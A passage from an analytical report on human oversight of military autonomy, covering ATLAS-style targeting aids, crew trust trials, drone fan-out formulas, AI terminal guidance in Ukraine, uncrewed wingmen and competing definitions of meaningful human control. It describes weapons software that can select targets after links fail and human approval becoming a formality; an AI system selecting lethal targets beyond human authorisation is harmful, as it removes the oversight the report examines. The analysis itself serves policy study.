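Israel has explored a similar vehicle in its Carmel programme. In 2019 Elbit, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries each demonstrated a version that two soldiers operated with the hatches shut. Such a demonstration can show that two people can drive, search and shoot, but it is less useful for judging how they would manage after three nights with little sleep and nobody to take over.

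### From search to shot

Suppose a two-person crew comes over a rise in a vehicle with software similar to ATLAS, the American targeting prototype.

1. A sensor sweeps the ground, and the software marks three objects.
2. It ranks them. A missile launcher comes first, then a tank, then a lorry, because an engineer decided that the most dangerous object should head the list.
3. The commander touches the first picture. The gun swings onto the object, and the software recommends ammunition.
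4. He studies the object through the gun's sight and decides whether it is an enemy launcher.
5. He fires. The picture of the tank is already waiting.

ATLAS became controversial in February 2019, when the Army invited companies to a meeting about it. The second A in its name then stood for "Automated", which was later changed to "Aided". The meeting notice asked for technology that would let vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times as fast as crews could by hand. Since "engage" normally includes firing, journalists had some reason to write about killing machines. The Army insisted that a person would still decide whether to fire, and it added a statement to the notice that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applied.

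The Army was right about the trigger, but the demand for speed deserved more attention than it got. A requirement for overall speed can take time away from identifying the target, the one step that the Army says it wants to leave to a person. Suppose a crew needs 15 seconds by hand: six to find the target, four to identify it and five to aim and fire. Three times as fast means five seconds in all. If the machine cuts finding, aiming and firing from 11 seconds to two, the commander has three seconds to identify the target. If it cuts them only to three and a half, he has one and a half.

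His consent is most likely to become routine at step 4, when the software has already labeled the object, the gun is pointing at it and the ammunition is ready. If the last ten labels were right, another careful look will seem like a waste of time.

Designers could make this less likely by withholding the label until the commander has seen the magnified picture, and by making "not a target" as easy to press as the trigger. These changes would not be enough alone, since the students in the simulated drone mission deferred to the robot even after recording their own judgment. The vehicle should also record how long the commander looks before each shot. If that time falls from three seconds to half a second over a week of exercises, he has probably stopped identifying targets.

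### What soldiers did at Fort Carson

A 2020 live-fire trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, provides the most useful evidence on reliance. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues studied soldiers who operated armed robotic vehicles alongside a crewed one in gunnery and tactical exercises. The teams often reached the Army's qualifying gunnery scores, but the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to use the automation, even after substantial training. They reported low to moderate trust.

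The soldiers' behaviour here matched their attitude, and they had a real choice between doing a task themselves and leaving it to the machine. It is harder to say whether they chose well. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the equipment was at an early stage and completely new to the soldiers, so working by hand may have been sensible. To find out, the Army would have to make the same crews fire exercises both with and without the automation.

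The gunnery scores can be misleading for the same reason. If a crew qualifies while steering and aiming by hand, its score shows that the crew is good, but an official who read only the scores might conclude that the automation was ready.

Brewer and colleagues also analysed what the crews said to each other. The better crews spoke more formally and used more words connected with perception, such as seeing and hearing. Saying what they see may help crew members keep track of events, or well-trained crews may just be better at both. If the talk does help, a two-person crew with a silent screen in place of a third member has less of it.

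### Seven people and three vehicles

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) describes an Army concept in which one crewed vehicle carries seven people. Two operate that vehicle, two operate each of its two robotic escorts, and the seventh may command all three vehicles. Three Abrams tanks need 12 soldiers, so the arrangement reduces the crew by only five. All seven ride together, so a single missile could kill them and leave both robots without operators.

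*Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes an Army Research Laboratory trial of this arrangement in a simulator. Over two weeks, seven soldiers with an average of 20 years in the Army went through 17 scenarios of about an hour each, with missions such as attacking, defending in a hurry and reacting to artillery. Only six took part in the first week, so the gunner of the crewed vehicle also commanded. The seventh soldier joined in the second week and took over command.

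The crew always had software that marked targets and a shared digital map. In some missions it also had new aids: a display that automatically showed the commander fuel, ammunition and casualties; a playbook of formations he could send to the others' screens; and voice commands for editing the map. With these aids, the soldiers took less time to hit the enemy after first detecting a shot. Physical signs of workload also fell, and they fell more in the crew of six. The soldiers reported less mental workload when they had a separate commander.

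In the crew of six, as in the Wolf, the same person commanded and fired. The result suggests that combining these jobs is tiring and that good displays can relieve some of the strain. But the larger crew also had a week more practice, which alone could have made the work feel easier. With only one group, the trial can't separate the effect of practice from that of the seventh soldier. The target-marking software was on throughout, so the trial also can't show whether it made crews faster or more careless.

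### Orders from a person, a robot and a computer

In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot* (2023), Camacho, Bolton and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested whether people are more or less likely to obey an instruction to fire when it comes from a machine. Their 14 participants were five students, five officer trainees and four serving soldiers. Each participant viewed a slide show of armed robots or drones and made 54 decisions about whether to shoot, with up to 20 seconds per decision. A person, a small humanoid robot and a computer voice each gave 18 of the instructions. The researchers warned participants that the instructions might be wrong.

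The students mostly ignored the instructions and shot as they saw fit, while the trainees and soldiers waited to hear each instruction in full. Soldiers made the right choice about 17.3 times in 18, and students about 16.8 times. The difference was statistically significant but was only half a target. The soldiers' training could explain it as well as their attention to the voice could.

All the soldiers said aloud that they recognised when not to shoot, yet some of them then shot anyway, which is more worrying than the scores. Only four soldiers took part, and they fired by clicking a mouse, which is easier to do by mistake than firing a cannon. Still, a tank that requires its commander only to identify the target would miss this kind of error.

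The soldiers reported that they preferred instructions from a person. The workload ratings add little because the paper reports them inconsistently. The robot caused the least workload according to the summary but the most according to the results. Participants never looked at the robot once the task had begun, so its humanlike body can hardly have affected them from then on.

### What crews said they felt

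Other vehicle studies mainly measured attitudes. In one Army-funded experiment, 22 teams of three searched for enemy infantry in the video game Minecraft. In each team, two members each operated a robotic vehicle and the third coordinated. Hidden experimenters simulated the vehicles' autonomy. Only two of the 44 operators had military experience.

After each of six phases, the operators rated on a seven-point scale how much they could rely on their robot, the other operator, the coordinator and the team. In the third phase, one of the two robots broke down and the other had to help it. Average trust in the robot fell from 6.3 to 5.3, then returned to 6.3 two phases later. Trust in the team barely changed. The researchers traced the fall mainly to one of the two operator positions, usually the one whose robot still worked, but average trust in the robot fell in both positions.

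If an officer asks his crew after an exercise whether they trust the team, they may therefore say yes even if the team includes a robot nobody wants to depend on. He should ask about each machine separately. The ratings don't show whether the operators would have left the robot behind, because the mission didn't give them that choice.

An earlier study with West Point cadets was part of Wingman, an Army project that paired a crewed vehicle with an armed robotic one. Army Research Laboratory's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) reports that two cadets drove the robot and operated its weapon in a simulator that ran the real vehicle's software. An Army researcher who had served as a master sergeant acted as their commander. The researchers collected questionnaires, recordings, heart rates and gunnery scores based on speed and precision.

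The announcement gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. The crews' reported trust is hard to separate from the effect of having a commander who knew the system well, and a newly formed platoon won't have such a commander. The study mainly tested ways to measure trust, and it is more useful for that than as evidence that cadets will rely on an armed robot.

To look for measures of trust, Crowell and colleagues compared about 300 physical and behavioural variables from the seven soldiers in the simulator with the soldiers' questionnaire answers. The variables that correlated with trust included heart rate, breathing, pupil size and some features of speech. Crowell's team hopes that a vehicle could one day monitor such signals and intervene when trust is too high or too low.

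Commanders are a long way from being able to use these measurements to monitor trust. Even if none of the 300 variables were related to trust, about 15 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance for each trust rating. Heart rate and breathing were also related both to trust in other people and to trust in the machines, so a commander couldn't tell from a change in them which kind of trust had changed. Crowell and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and plan experiments that deliberately raise and lower trust.

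Soldiers' answers to positive questions about automation, such as whether they could trust it, were almost unrelated to their answers to negative ones, such as whether they were suspicious of it. A soldier can apparently find a system dependable and still be wary of it, and averaging the two sets of answers would hide this.

### What is different inside a tank

None of these studies took place in combat, and only the one at Fort Carson clearly involved live fire.

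A commander with his head out of an Abrams turret can look around and listen. In the M1E3 and the XM30, he sits in the hull and depends on cameras and sights once the hatches are shut. If the recognition software uses the same cameras, he can no longer check its labels independently, because mud on one lens could cause errors in both his view and the software's output. He should have at least one sight that the software doesn't use.

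Noise makes it harder for any machine to recognize speech. The robot in the Virginia experiment misheard 96 of 252 spoken cues (38%) in the basement of a university building. Better speech recognition would make far fewer errors, but in a tank it would also have to work over the noise of an engine, a cannon and several people talking on the radio.

Friendly vehicles may be closer to a tank than the enemy is. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed seven of the nine Abrams tanks the U.S. Army lost. Crews had no recognition software then, so identifying targets by eye is also risky. Software that reliably recognised an Abrams from behind, at night and through smoke could save lives. It would also have to recognise the Army's own robots.

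A shot can still be unsafe when the machine has labelled the target correctly. In one of the Virginia scenarios, participants received a machine instruction to fire a heavy machine gun at an enemy with friendly troops within 1,000 metres. The trained participants recognised that they should hold fire, because they knew how far the bullets could travel and who was nearby.

The commander also shares the danger. If he waits to identify an object and it turns out to be an enemy tank, he and his crew may die. Camacho and colleagues argue that trust matters little under such pressure, since soldiers will use whatever helps them survive. That is plausible, but their experiment did not measure trust or how soldiers behave in danger.

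The shared danger is a good argument for robotic escorts, even though the first American programme failed. When a robot meets an unidentified vehicle first, the commander can hold fire for another ten seconds and risk only the robot. He will do so only if his superiors have already made clear that they would rather lose a robot than hit a friendly crew.

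## Drone operators and pilots supervising several aircraft

A tank commander with robotic escorts supervises one or two machines. Drone units and air forces want one person to supervise many more, because trained people are scarce and uncrewed aircraft are getting cheaper. How many aircraft one person can supervise depends on how long each can operate without help, how much attention it then needs, and whether the person only directs the aircraft or also assesses what they find.

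### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, reasoned that a robot gives a person more leverage if it copes alone for a long time and needs only a short interaction. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a machine before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore its performance. Suppose a drone can search a road for 90 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 15 seconds. While the first drone searches, the operator has time to instruct six others, so one operator can handle seven drones in total, a fan-out of 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7.

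This assumes that he turns to each drone the moment it needs him. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone also waits 15 seconds for attention, the answer falls to 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. The second kind of wait comes from lost situational awareness and can last from seconds to minutes. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, each operator supervised four identical drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes on their own, while the operator replanned after unexpected events and gave some of the commands to arm and fire. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by up to 67%, mostly because of lost awareness. The cut was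 still 36% with a highly automated system, in which the operator only had to notice and handle exceptions.

An operator also needs some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each drone occupies the operator for 15 seconds out of every 105, so seven drones would keep him busy all the time and five would keep him busy 71% of the time. Four is therefore a sensible limit even if no drone ever has to wait for attention.

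### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the machines as identical and independent. Cummings and Mitchell intended it as an upper limit, and in combat the real number will usually be lower.

Danger changes both times in the formula. If the enemy starts shooting at the drones, the operator might need to check each one every 30 seconds and spend 20 seconds choosing a safer route. The fan-out is then 30 ÷ 20 + 1 = 2.5, so he can handle two drones instead of seven.

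Drones in combat also tend to need their operator's attention at the same time. If a jammer disrupts all seven at once, the last one waits 90 seconds while the operator deals with the other six. A unit that gives each operator as many drones as he can manage on a quiet day will have too few operators when this happens.

Trust also affects fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common models overestimated fan-out. Their own model predicts that fan-out falls further below the robot's potential as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

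Both over-trust and under-trust can therefore reduce fan-out. If the operator doesn't trust the drone to search for more than 45 seconds, he will interrupt it twice as often as necessary and manage only 45 ÷ 15 + 1 = 4 drones. If he thinks it can search for 180 seconds, he will believe he can manage 13. But each drone will then wait 90 seconds for help, and the formula with waiting time gives 90 ÷ (15 + 90) + 1, which is less than two.

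### Experiments with several drones

Experiments have produced very different limits on how many machines one person can supervise. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that users in Olsen and Wood's experiment gained little from having more than about eight simulated robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one person commanded eight to twelve. Other researchers found that supervising three aircraft was already difficult.

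The tasks explain much of the difference. Telling a robot which room to search takes a few seconds, and the robot can then search on its own. An operator who has to watch video from several drones can't neglect any of them for long, however well they fly.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, kept the number of drones at four and varied how much the software did. Their 41 participants watched four live camera views and had to identify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a road without enemies for a supply convoy. Each flew four missions of about five minutes, one at each level of automation:

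- In the manual condition, the drones photographed soldiers and the participant labelled them.
- In the advice condition, the software also suggested a label.
- In the consent condition, the software filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- In the veto condition, the software labelled the soldiers and filed the results, which the participant could review and change.

The drones missed two soldiers in every mission, and in the three conditions with software labels they also mislabelled two.

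| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (higher is worse) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Advice hardly helped, probably because participants still had to study each picture and enter a label. Consent and veto both improved accuracy and reduced workload, with no significant difference between them. But participants corrected fewer of the software's wrong labels as automation increased, and the fewest under veto. Under veto they also found the fewest of the soldiers the software had missed, although they had the most time to look.

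The accuracy scores don't show this, because the software was right most of the time. It found 24 of 26 soldiers and labelled 22 of them correctly. If the scores count all 26, a participant who did nothing under veto would have scored about 85%. Participants scored 88.5%, so each added about one correct identification per mission.

Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent, and I would too for a task like this one, but the evidence is thin. The counts of wrong roads are too small to rank the conditions, and more than half of the participants had never flown a drone. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or behaviour were far from the average, which is a problem in a study of trust because an army needs to know how operators who trust everything behave.

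Reported trust didn't differ significantly between the conditions, so a commander could not have learned from a trust questionnaire that people were catching fewer mistakes. Some participants said they just had to trust the drone when they had no time to check the advice. In this report's terms, they were relying on the drone, whether or not they trusted it.

### Moving many drones and judging many targets

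An operator can far exceed a fan-out of seven by giving one order to a whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that a single command to several robots divides the interaction time among them. If it takes 15 seconds to tell 100 drones to surround a village, the operator has spent 0.15 seconds per drone. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, which had members of the public steer large swarms of very simple robots online, found some tasks in which the benefit of adding robots never levelled off.

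The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried this outdoors in a programme called OFFSET, which aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and two colleagues studied the person who commanded one team's swarm at the last field exercise, in 2021. They concluded that one person could deploy 100 robots of different kinds on realistic missions. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but he completed the missions.

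This is much better evidence than a desktop simulation, because real robots break down, lose their radio links and run out of battery. But it comes from a specialist who knew the system, and planners can't count on an operator completing missions while overloaded for a whole night. The result is also about directing robots rather than identifying targets. In the exercises, coded tags stood for enemies and other things to find, and a robot can read a tag without anyone having to decide whether a blurred figure is carrying a rifle or a spade.

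An operator can send one command to a whole swarm but has to judge each target separately. If the 100 drones around the village each find a possible fighter, the operator has 100 pictures to study, which takes more than half an hour at 20 seconds each. He could order the swarm to attack everything it recognises as a fighter, which takes a few seconds, but then software selects the targets. The number of drones one person can control therefore shows little about how many attacks that person can properly approve.

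### A drone that completes its attack without a radio link

In Ukraine, most small attack drones still have an operator each, so the limit on how many aircraft one person can control is less of a problem there than jamming. Many operators steer by live video, and the picture often breaks up as the drone gets low and close to its target, where hills block the signal and the enemy's jammers are strongest. Engineers have therefore developed software that takes over steering for the last part of the flight.

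Suppose an operator is flying such a drone towards an enemy truck at 20 metres per second. The distances here are invented.

| Distance to the truck | What happens | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | He recognises the truck on his screen and decides to attack it | Turn away or keep watching |
| 400 m | He marks the truck, and the software begins to track it and steer | Cancel the attack or choose another target |
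| 300 m | Jamming cuts the radio link | Nothing |
| 0 m | The drone hits the truck 15 seconds later | Nothing |

The operator exercised engagement authority when he marked one particular truck at 400 metres. The software then chose only the drone's path to it. Under the American directive, the drone would therefore normally count as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though nobody can control it for the last 15 seconds.

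In those seconds, the truck could stop beside an ambulance, or its driver could get out with his hands up. A tank crew can't recall a shell either, but a shell covers 300 metres in about a fifth of a second, so much less can change before it lands. If the operator marks the target earlier, the drone copes better with jamming, but more can change before it hits.

The drone may also lose sight of the truck, for example under trees. If the software then abandons the attack and flies the drone into an empty field, the operator's choice still limits what the drone can attack. If it finds another truck and attacks it, the software has selected the target, and the drone has become an autonomous weapon system during the flight. The two kinds of drone could look identical from outside, so a commander has to know what his drones do after they lose a target.

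### How common this is in Ukraine

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are estimates, and nobody has published a controlled comparison. If they are roughly right, a unit that needed six or seven drones for each hit now needs one or two. But Bondar also reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024 had such AI guidance. That proportion has probably grown a lot since, because guidance modules have become cheaper.

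Evidence that software selects the targets is much weaker. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief about Ukraine's use of these systems says that full autonomy is rare, that operators approve or supervise most systems, and that the autonomy mainly helps drones reach a chosen target, fly through jamming or avoid collisions. The article gives no data for "most", but understating autonomy would not obviously help its argument that human oversight is eroding.

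The clearest exception it describes is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Its intended targets have nobody on board, though a mistake can still hurt people. The accounts of drones that chose ground targets for themselves, such as the attack near Bakhmut, come mostly from people who make or use the drones and have reasons to exaggerate what the software can do. Governments have reasons to hide it. A drone that can recognise a tank may also be used only against tanks that an operator picked.

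Ukrainian units have strong reasons to want more autonomy. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week after Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, began hunting them. Wounded soldiers wait between 24 and 72 hours for evacuation. Many front-line units are at 50–60% of their intended strength, and some are at 30%. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his eventual goal is full autonomy.

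Remote control can keep people out of danger without letting software choose targets. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held positions at the front for 45 days. People controlled them from safe places and reloaded them every 48 hours. This protects soldiers but hardly reduces the number needed, since somebody still has to operate each robot. A shortage of people is therefore a stronger reason than danger to let software choose targets.

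Some operators have good reasons to do without the guidance software. Many drones now trail a thin optical fibre that jammers cannot block, so the operator can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment, though the fibre limits the range and can snag on trees or break. A skilled pilot with a clear signal may also hit a moving vehicle more reliably than software that loses it in smoke. A one-way drone can cost as little as $400, so even a cheap guidance module adds noticeably to the price.

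### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot has less attention for drones than an operator in a shelter, because he also has to fly and survive. In the first example, each drone took 15 seconds out of every 105, or 14% of the operator's time. If flying his own jet takes 60% of a pilot's time, he can supervise two such drones, assuming he keeps no time in reserve.

The U.S. Air Force is counting on its collaborative combat aircraft to need much less attention than that. It wants more than 150 of them ready for combat by the end of the decade, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*, and signed contracts with Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026.

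In autumn 2026, it was still an open question whether pilots would rely on the drones they supervise. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote in September that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall had focused on training, saying that people have to build up a basis for trust over time, in simulators and in the field (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

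Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey describes the goal as "high trust human machine teams" in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, the record of a panel held by an association that supports the Air Force. On the same panel, Colonel Timothy Helfrich expected crewed and uncrewed aircraft to work together at scale in large exercises within five years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Cropsey had earlier recommended giving AI narrow jobs, so that operators would have a good idea of what results to expect and could second-guess them. His two statements are compatible if trust is supposed to come from checking the results, but they conflict if the teams are supposed to act faster than anyone can check.

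The sharpest disagreement is over what the aircraft should be permitted to do on their own. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, the test pilot who wants a manual for commanding such aircraft expects software to one day handle everything from engine start to landing except "target selection and weapon employment". Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons that disable drones, goes further. At an Air Force conference in September 2026, he described a progression in which people are in the loop at first, but eventually only start it and end up outside it (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*).

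Hiatt was talking about defence against many drones with seconds to react, where people already accept more automation than they would for an attack. He also has a product to sell. The trust he described was an airman's confidence that the beam will bring down a drone cheaply and save scarce interceptors. That confidence can be justified even if the airman doesn't know whether the software has picked out a hostile drone or a friendly one.

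### What flight tests and simulators have measured

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme chose dogfighting partly because pilots see it as a hard test of skill. In August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The software had perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have. DARPA then put such software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2023 flew it against a crewed F-16. It reported that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but it didn't announce who won.

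These flights show that software can fly close to another jet without breaking the safety rules, at least in a controlled area with pilots ready to intervene. They don't show how a pilot would divide his attention between his own fight and several uncrewed wingmen. Over 21 test flights, the engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to the flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Such frequent changes can improve a program quickly, but they give pilots little time to learn how it behaves.

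Scielzo and Lin mention that ACE also studied trust, by tracking pilots' eyes and how they handled the controls for the AI. Their own experiment with four uncrewed aircraft provides clearer figures. Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, and after each decision about a possible target, all participants learned whether the target was real. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust at 3.82 in missions where the advice was right or began well, and at 2.37 where it was wrong or began badly.

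The participants therefore adjusted their trust to the software's performance, but mostly at the start. Trust stayed high when the first three recommendations were right and the last two wrong, and low when the first three were wrong and the last two right. (A table in the paper gives a different order of good and bad advice for two missions, so the experiment should be repeated before the Air Force builds on this result.) Each new mission seemed to reset trust.

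If the pattern is real, the dangerous case is a pilot whose wingmen give good advice over open sea and then reach a coast full of decoys. He would soon find out in the simulator that he had attacked a decoy, but in combat he might never find out. Kendall's simulations should therefore include missions in which a reliable system becomes unreliable halfway through, and instructors should watch how long the pilot takes to notice.

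### Whether volume and speed make approval empty

The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces can nominally keep a human in the loop even when the number of targets and the speed of fighting make that person's approval meaningless. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets and decide which ones to hit with scarce ammunition.

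That figure alone doesn't show that validation has become a formality. It averages one identification every 50 seconds, day and night, which would overwhelm a single analyst but give ten on duty at a time more than eight minutes for each. Many identifications also never lead to an attack, because the target has moved or nobody has a weapon in range. The article doesn't report how many analysts do this work or how many identifications they reject.

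In a 2025 American experiment, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem, ExecutiveGov reports. The officer in charge welcomed the range of options, but no commander will read 300 plans. He will look at the few that software ranks highest, so whoever wrote the ranking rules will have made much of the decision before he sees any of them.

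The Ukrainian operator who marks a truck is in a better position. He found it himself or went to look at it, he can see it, and he attacks one target at a time. Most of the evidence suggests that small attack drones are still used this way, so speed does not appear to have made human approval a formality throughout the war. In air defence, approval is closer to a formality. A person who has a fraction of a second to approve an interception adds only delay. Octopus openly drops that approval, and people instead set the rules beforehand and supervise.

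## What makes human control over a weapon meaningful

The Ukrainian interceptor Octopus attacks Russian drones without anyone approving each interception. Its users could still claim to control it, because they decide where it operates and what it may attack. An officer who approves target after target without time to examine them could also claim control, because he presses the button. Judging either claim requires a definition of control, which people have argued over since 2013.

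### A phrase from a campaign group

In April 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 asked the British government to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that promise covered. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

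Article 36 later explained that it had added the word "meaningful" because hardly anyone accepts a machine that uses force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer tells him to, without understanding what is happening, isn't really in control either. In its early papers, the group therefore asked for good information about the target and its surroundings, a deliberate human act to start the attack, and people who answer for the result.

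Governments and researchers soon took up the phrase "meaningful human control," partly because people who disagreed about autonomous weapons could all support it. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that many people still find it vague and impractical.

### Three commanders

Any definition has to deal with cases like these, all invented.

- An approver sits at a screen where software shows him one labelled vehicle after another. He has two seconds to accept or reject each, and the drones attack nothing without his consent.
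- A planner sends a drone to attack self-propelled guns in a 2 by 2 kilometre square of evacuated farmland during the next 20 minutes. Testers have tried this version of the software in similar country. Jamming will cut the radio link soon after launch, so he won't be able to stop the drone.
- A supervisor watches an automatic air-defence battery. She has a working abort button and a minute to use it. Her display shows a label and a countdown, and she doesn't know what the label is based on.

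### Informed people and tested weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three conditions in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the think tank CNAS. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively.

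Horowitz and Scharre started from the weapons that armies already have. A gunner can't call back an artillery shell and often can't see where it lands. If control required the power to intervene until the last moment, most weapons of the past century would not meet the standard, with or without software. Horowitz and Scharre therefore don't include that power in their conditions for meaningful control.

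By this standard, the planner has control if his information about the farmland is good. The approver makes a conscious decision, but it is hardly an informed one unless he already knows the targets from another source. The supervisor has neither the information nor the training she needs.

The weakness of these conditions is that they don't specify how much time or information is "enough", so an army that wants to attack quickly can declare that two seconds and a label were enough, and no one can use the conditions to prove it wrong.

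### Reasons and a person who understands

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an act if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, a driver who would brake for a child is in control of the car even when no child appears.

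From this they derived two tests. A system passes the tracking test if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, if the commander has reason to spare civilians, the weapon has to behave differently when a bus stops beside the gun. A system passes the tracing test if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

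Neither test requires anyone to press a button. The planner's attack passes the tracing test because he understands the drone and chose its limits. It passes the tracking test only if the drone would hold fire when the bus arrived. Evacuating the farmland doesn't meet that condition, because it makes a bus unlikely without changing how the drone would respond to one.

The approver's attacks are harder to classify. They don't trace to him, because he doesn't understand what he approves. But they might trace to a senior officer who knows the software well and designed the procedure. If the software also responded to the right reasons, the system could be under meaningful human control even though the approver contributed nothing. The same could be true of the supervisor's battery, so these tests can't show that she herself has control.

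Testers would struggle to apply the tracking test. The reasons against firing at a gun include a surrendering crew, an ambulance, a ceasefire announced ten minutes ago and many others that nobody has listed. Probably no existing weapon would pass a test that required it to respond to all of them. A test limited to the reasons the weapon's designers thought of would be much easier to pass, but passing it would be much less reassuring.

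### Limits on target, area and time

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, started from the weapon's effects. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest it recommended a combination of limits:

- on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
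- on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale;
- on the situations in which people use it, for example only where there are no civilians;
- on how people work with it, so that they can supervise it effectively and intervene or switch it off in time.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the limit on targets. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, so they will probably still be lawful targets when the weapon arrives, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could target people without a significant risk of hitting civilians or people who are wounded or surrendering.

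A planner can reduce the expected harm from a drone by shortening its mission, without changing the drone itself. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour, on average, strays into the planner's square, and each arrives independently of the others. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%, during a 20-minute mission and 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, during a three-hour one. If the software mistakes one such vehicle in 100 for a gun, the planner should expect about 0.0033 wrong attacks in the short mission and 0.03 in the long one, which is nine times as many.

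The planner does well on every limit except the last, because he can't supervise the drone or switch it off. The approver's target list might satisfy the limit on targets, but two seconds is too little time to intervene effectively. The supervisor has enough time to intervene but can't tell when she should.

### Where the accounts part

| | Approver | Planner | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | No, he isn't informed | Yes, if his information is good | No, she lacks information and training |
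| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Perhaps, but through somebody else | Only if the drone responds to changes that matter | Perhaps, but through somebody else |
| Red Cross limits | No, he has too little time | Good limits, but no supervision | No, her supervision isn't effective |

These definitions differ most over the planner. Under Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, he can be in full control after the link fails, while the Red Cross wants people to be able to stop the weapon. Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund, whose work Hepworth and colleagues summarise, identified four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control. They are trained users with clear information, a predictable and well-tested weapon, a framework of accountability covering the weapon's whole life, and a way to intervene with enough time to think, which the planner would lack once the link failed.

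The power to intervene matters because predictions go wrong. It matters less when there is little time for anything to change, as when a drone hits a marked truck 15 seconds after losing its link. A strict requirement that a human be able to intervene would forbid that drone but allow the approver's procedure if he had an abort button, which seems backwards. Under a more sensible rule, the longer a weapon acts alone and the busier the area, the stronger the case would be for keeping a link or making the weapon stop without one.

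Article 36's original phrase also leaves unclear what counts as one attack. The planner's drone might carry three missiles and hit three guns in 20 minutes. If that is one attack, his order covered it, but if it is three, he never decided on the second or third. An army could stretch a single "attack" to cover a week and a whole province, so a rule about control over individual attacks needs a limit on their size.

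### Control spread over a weapon's life

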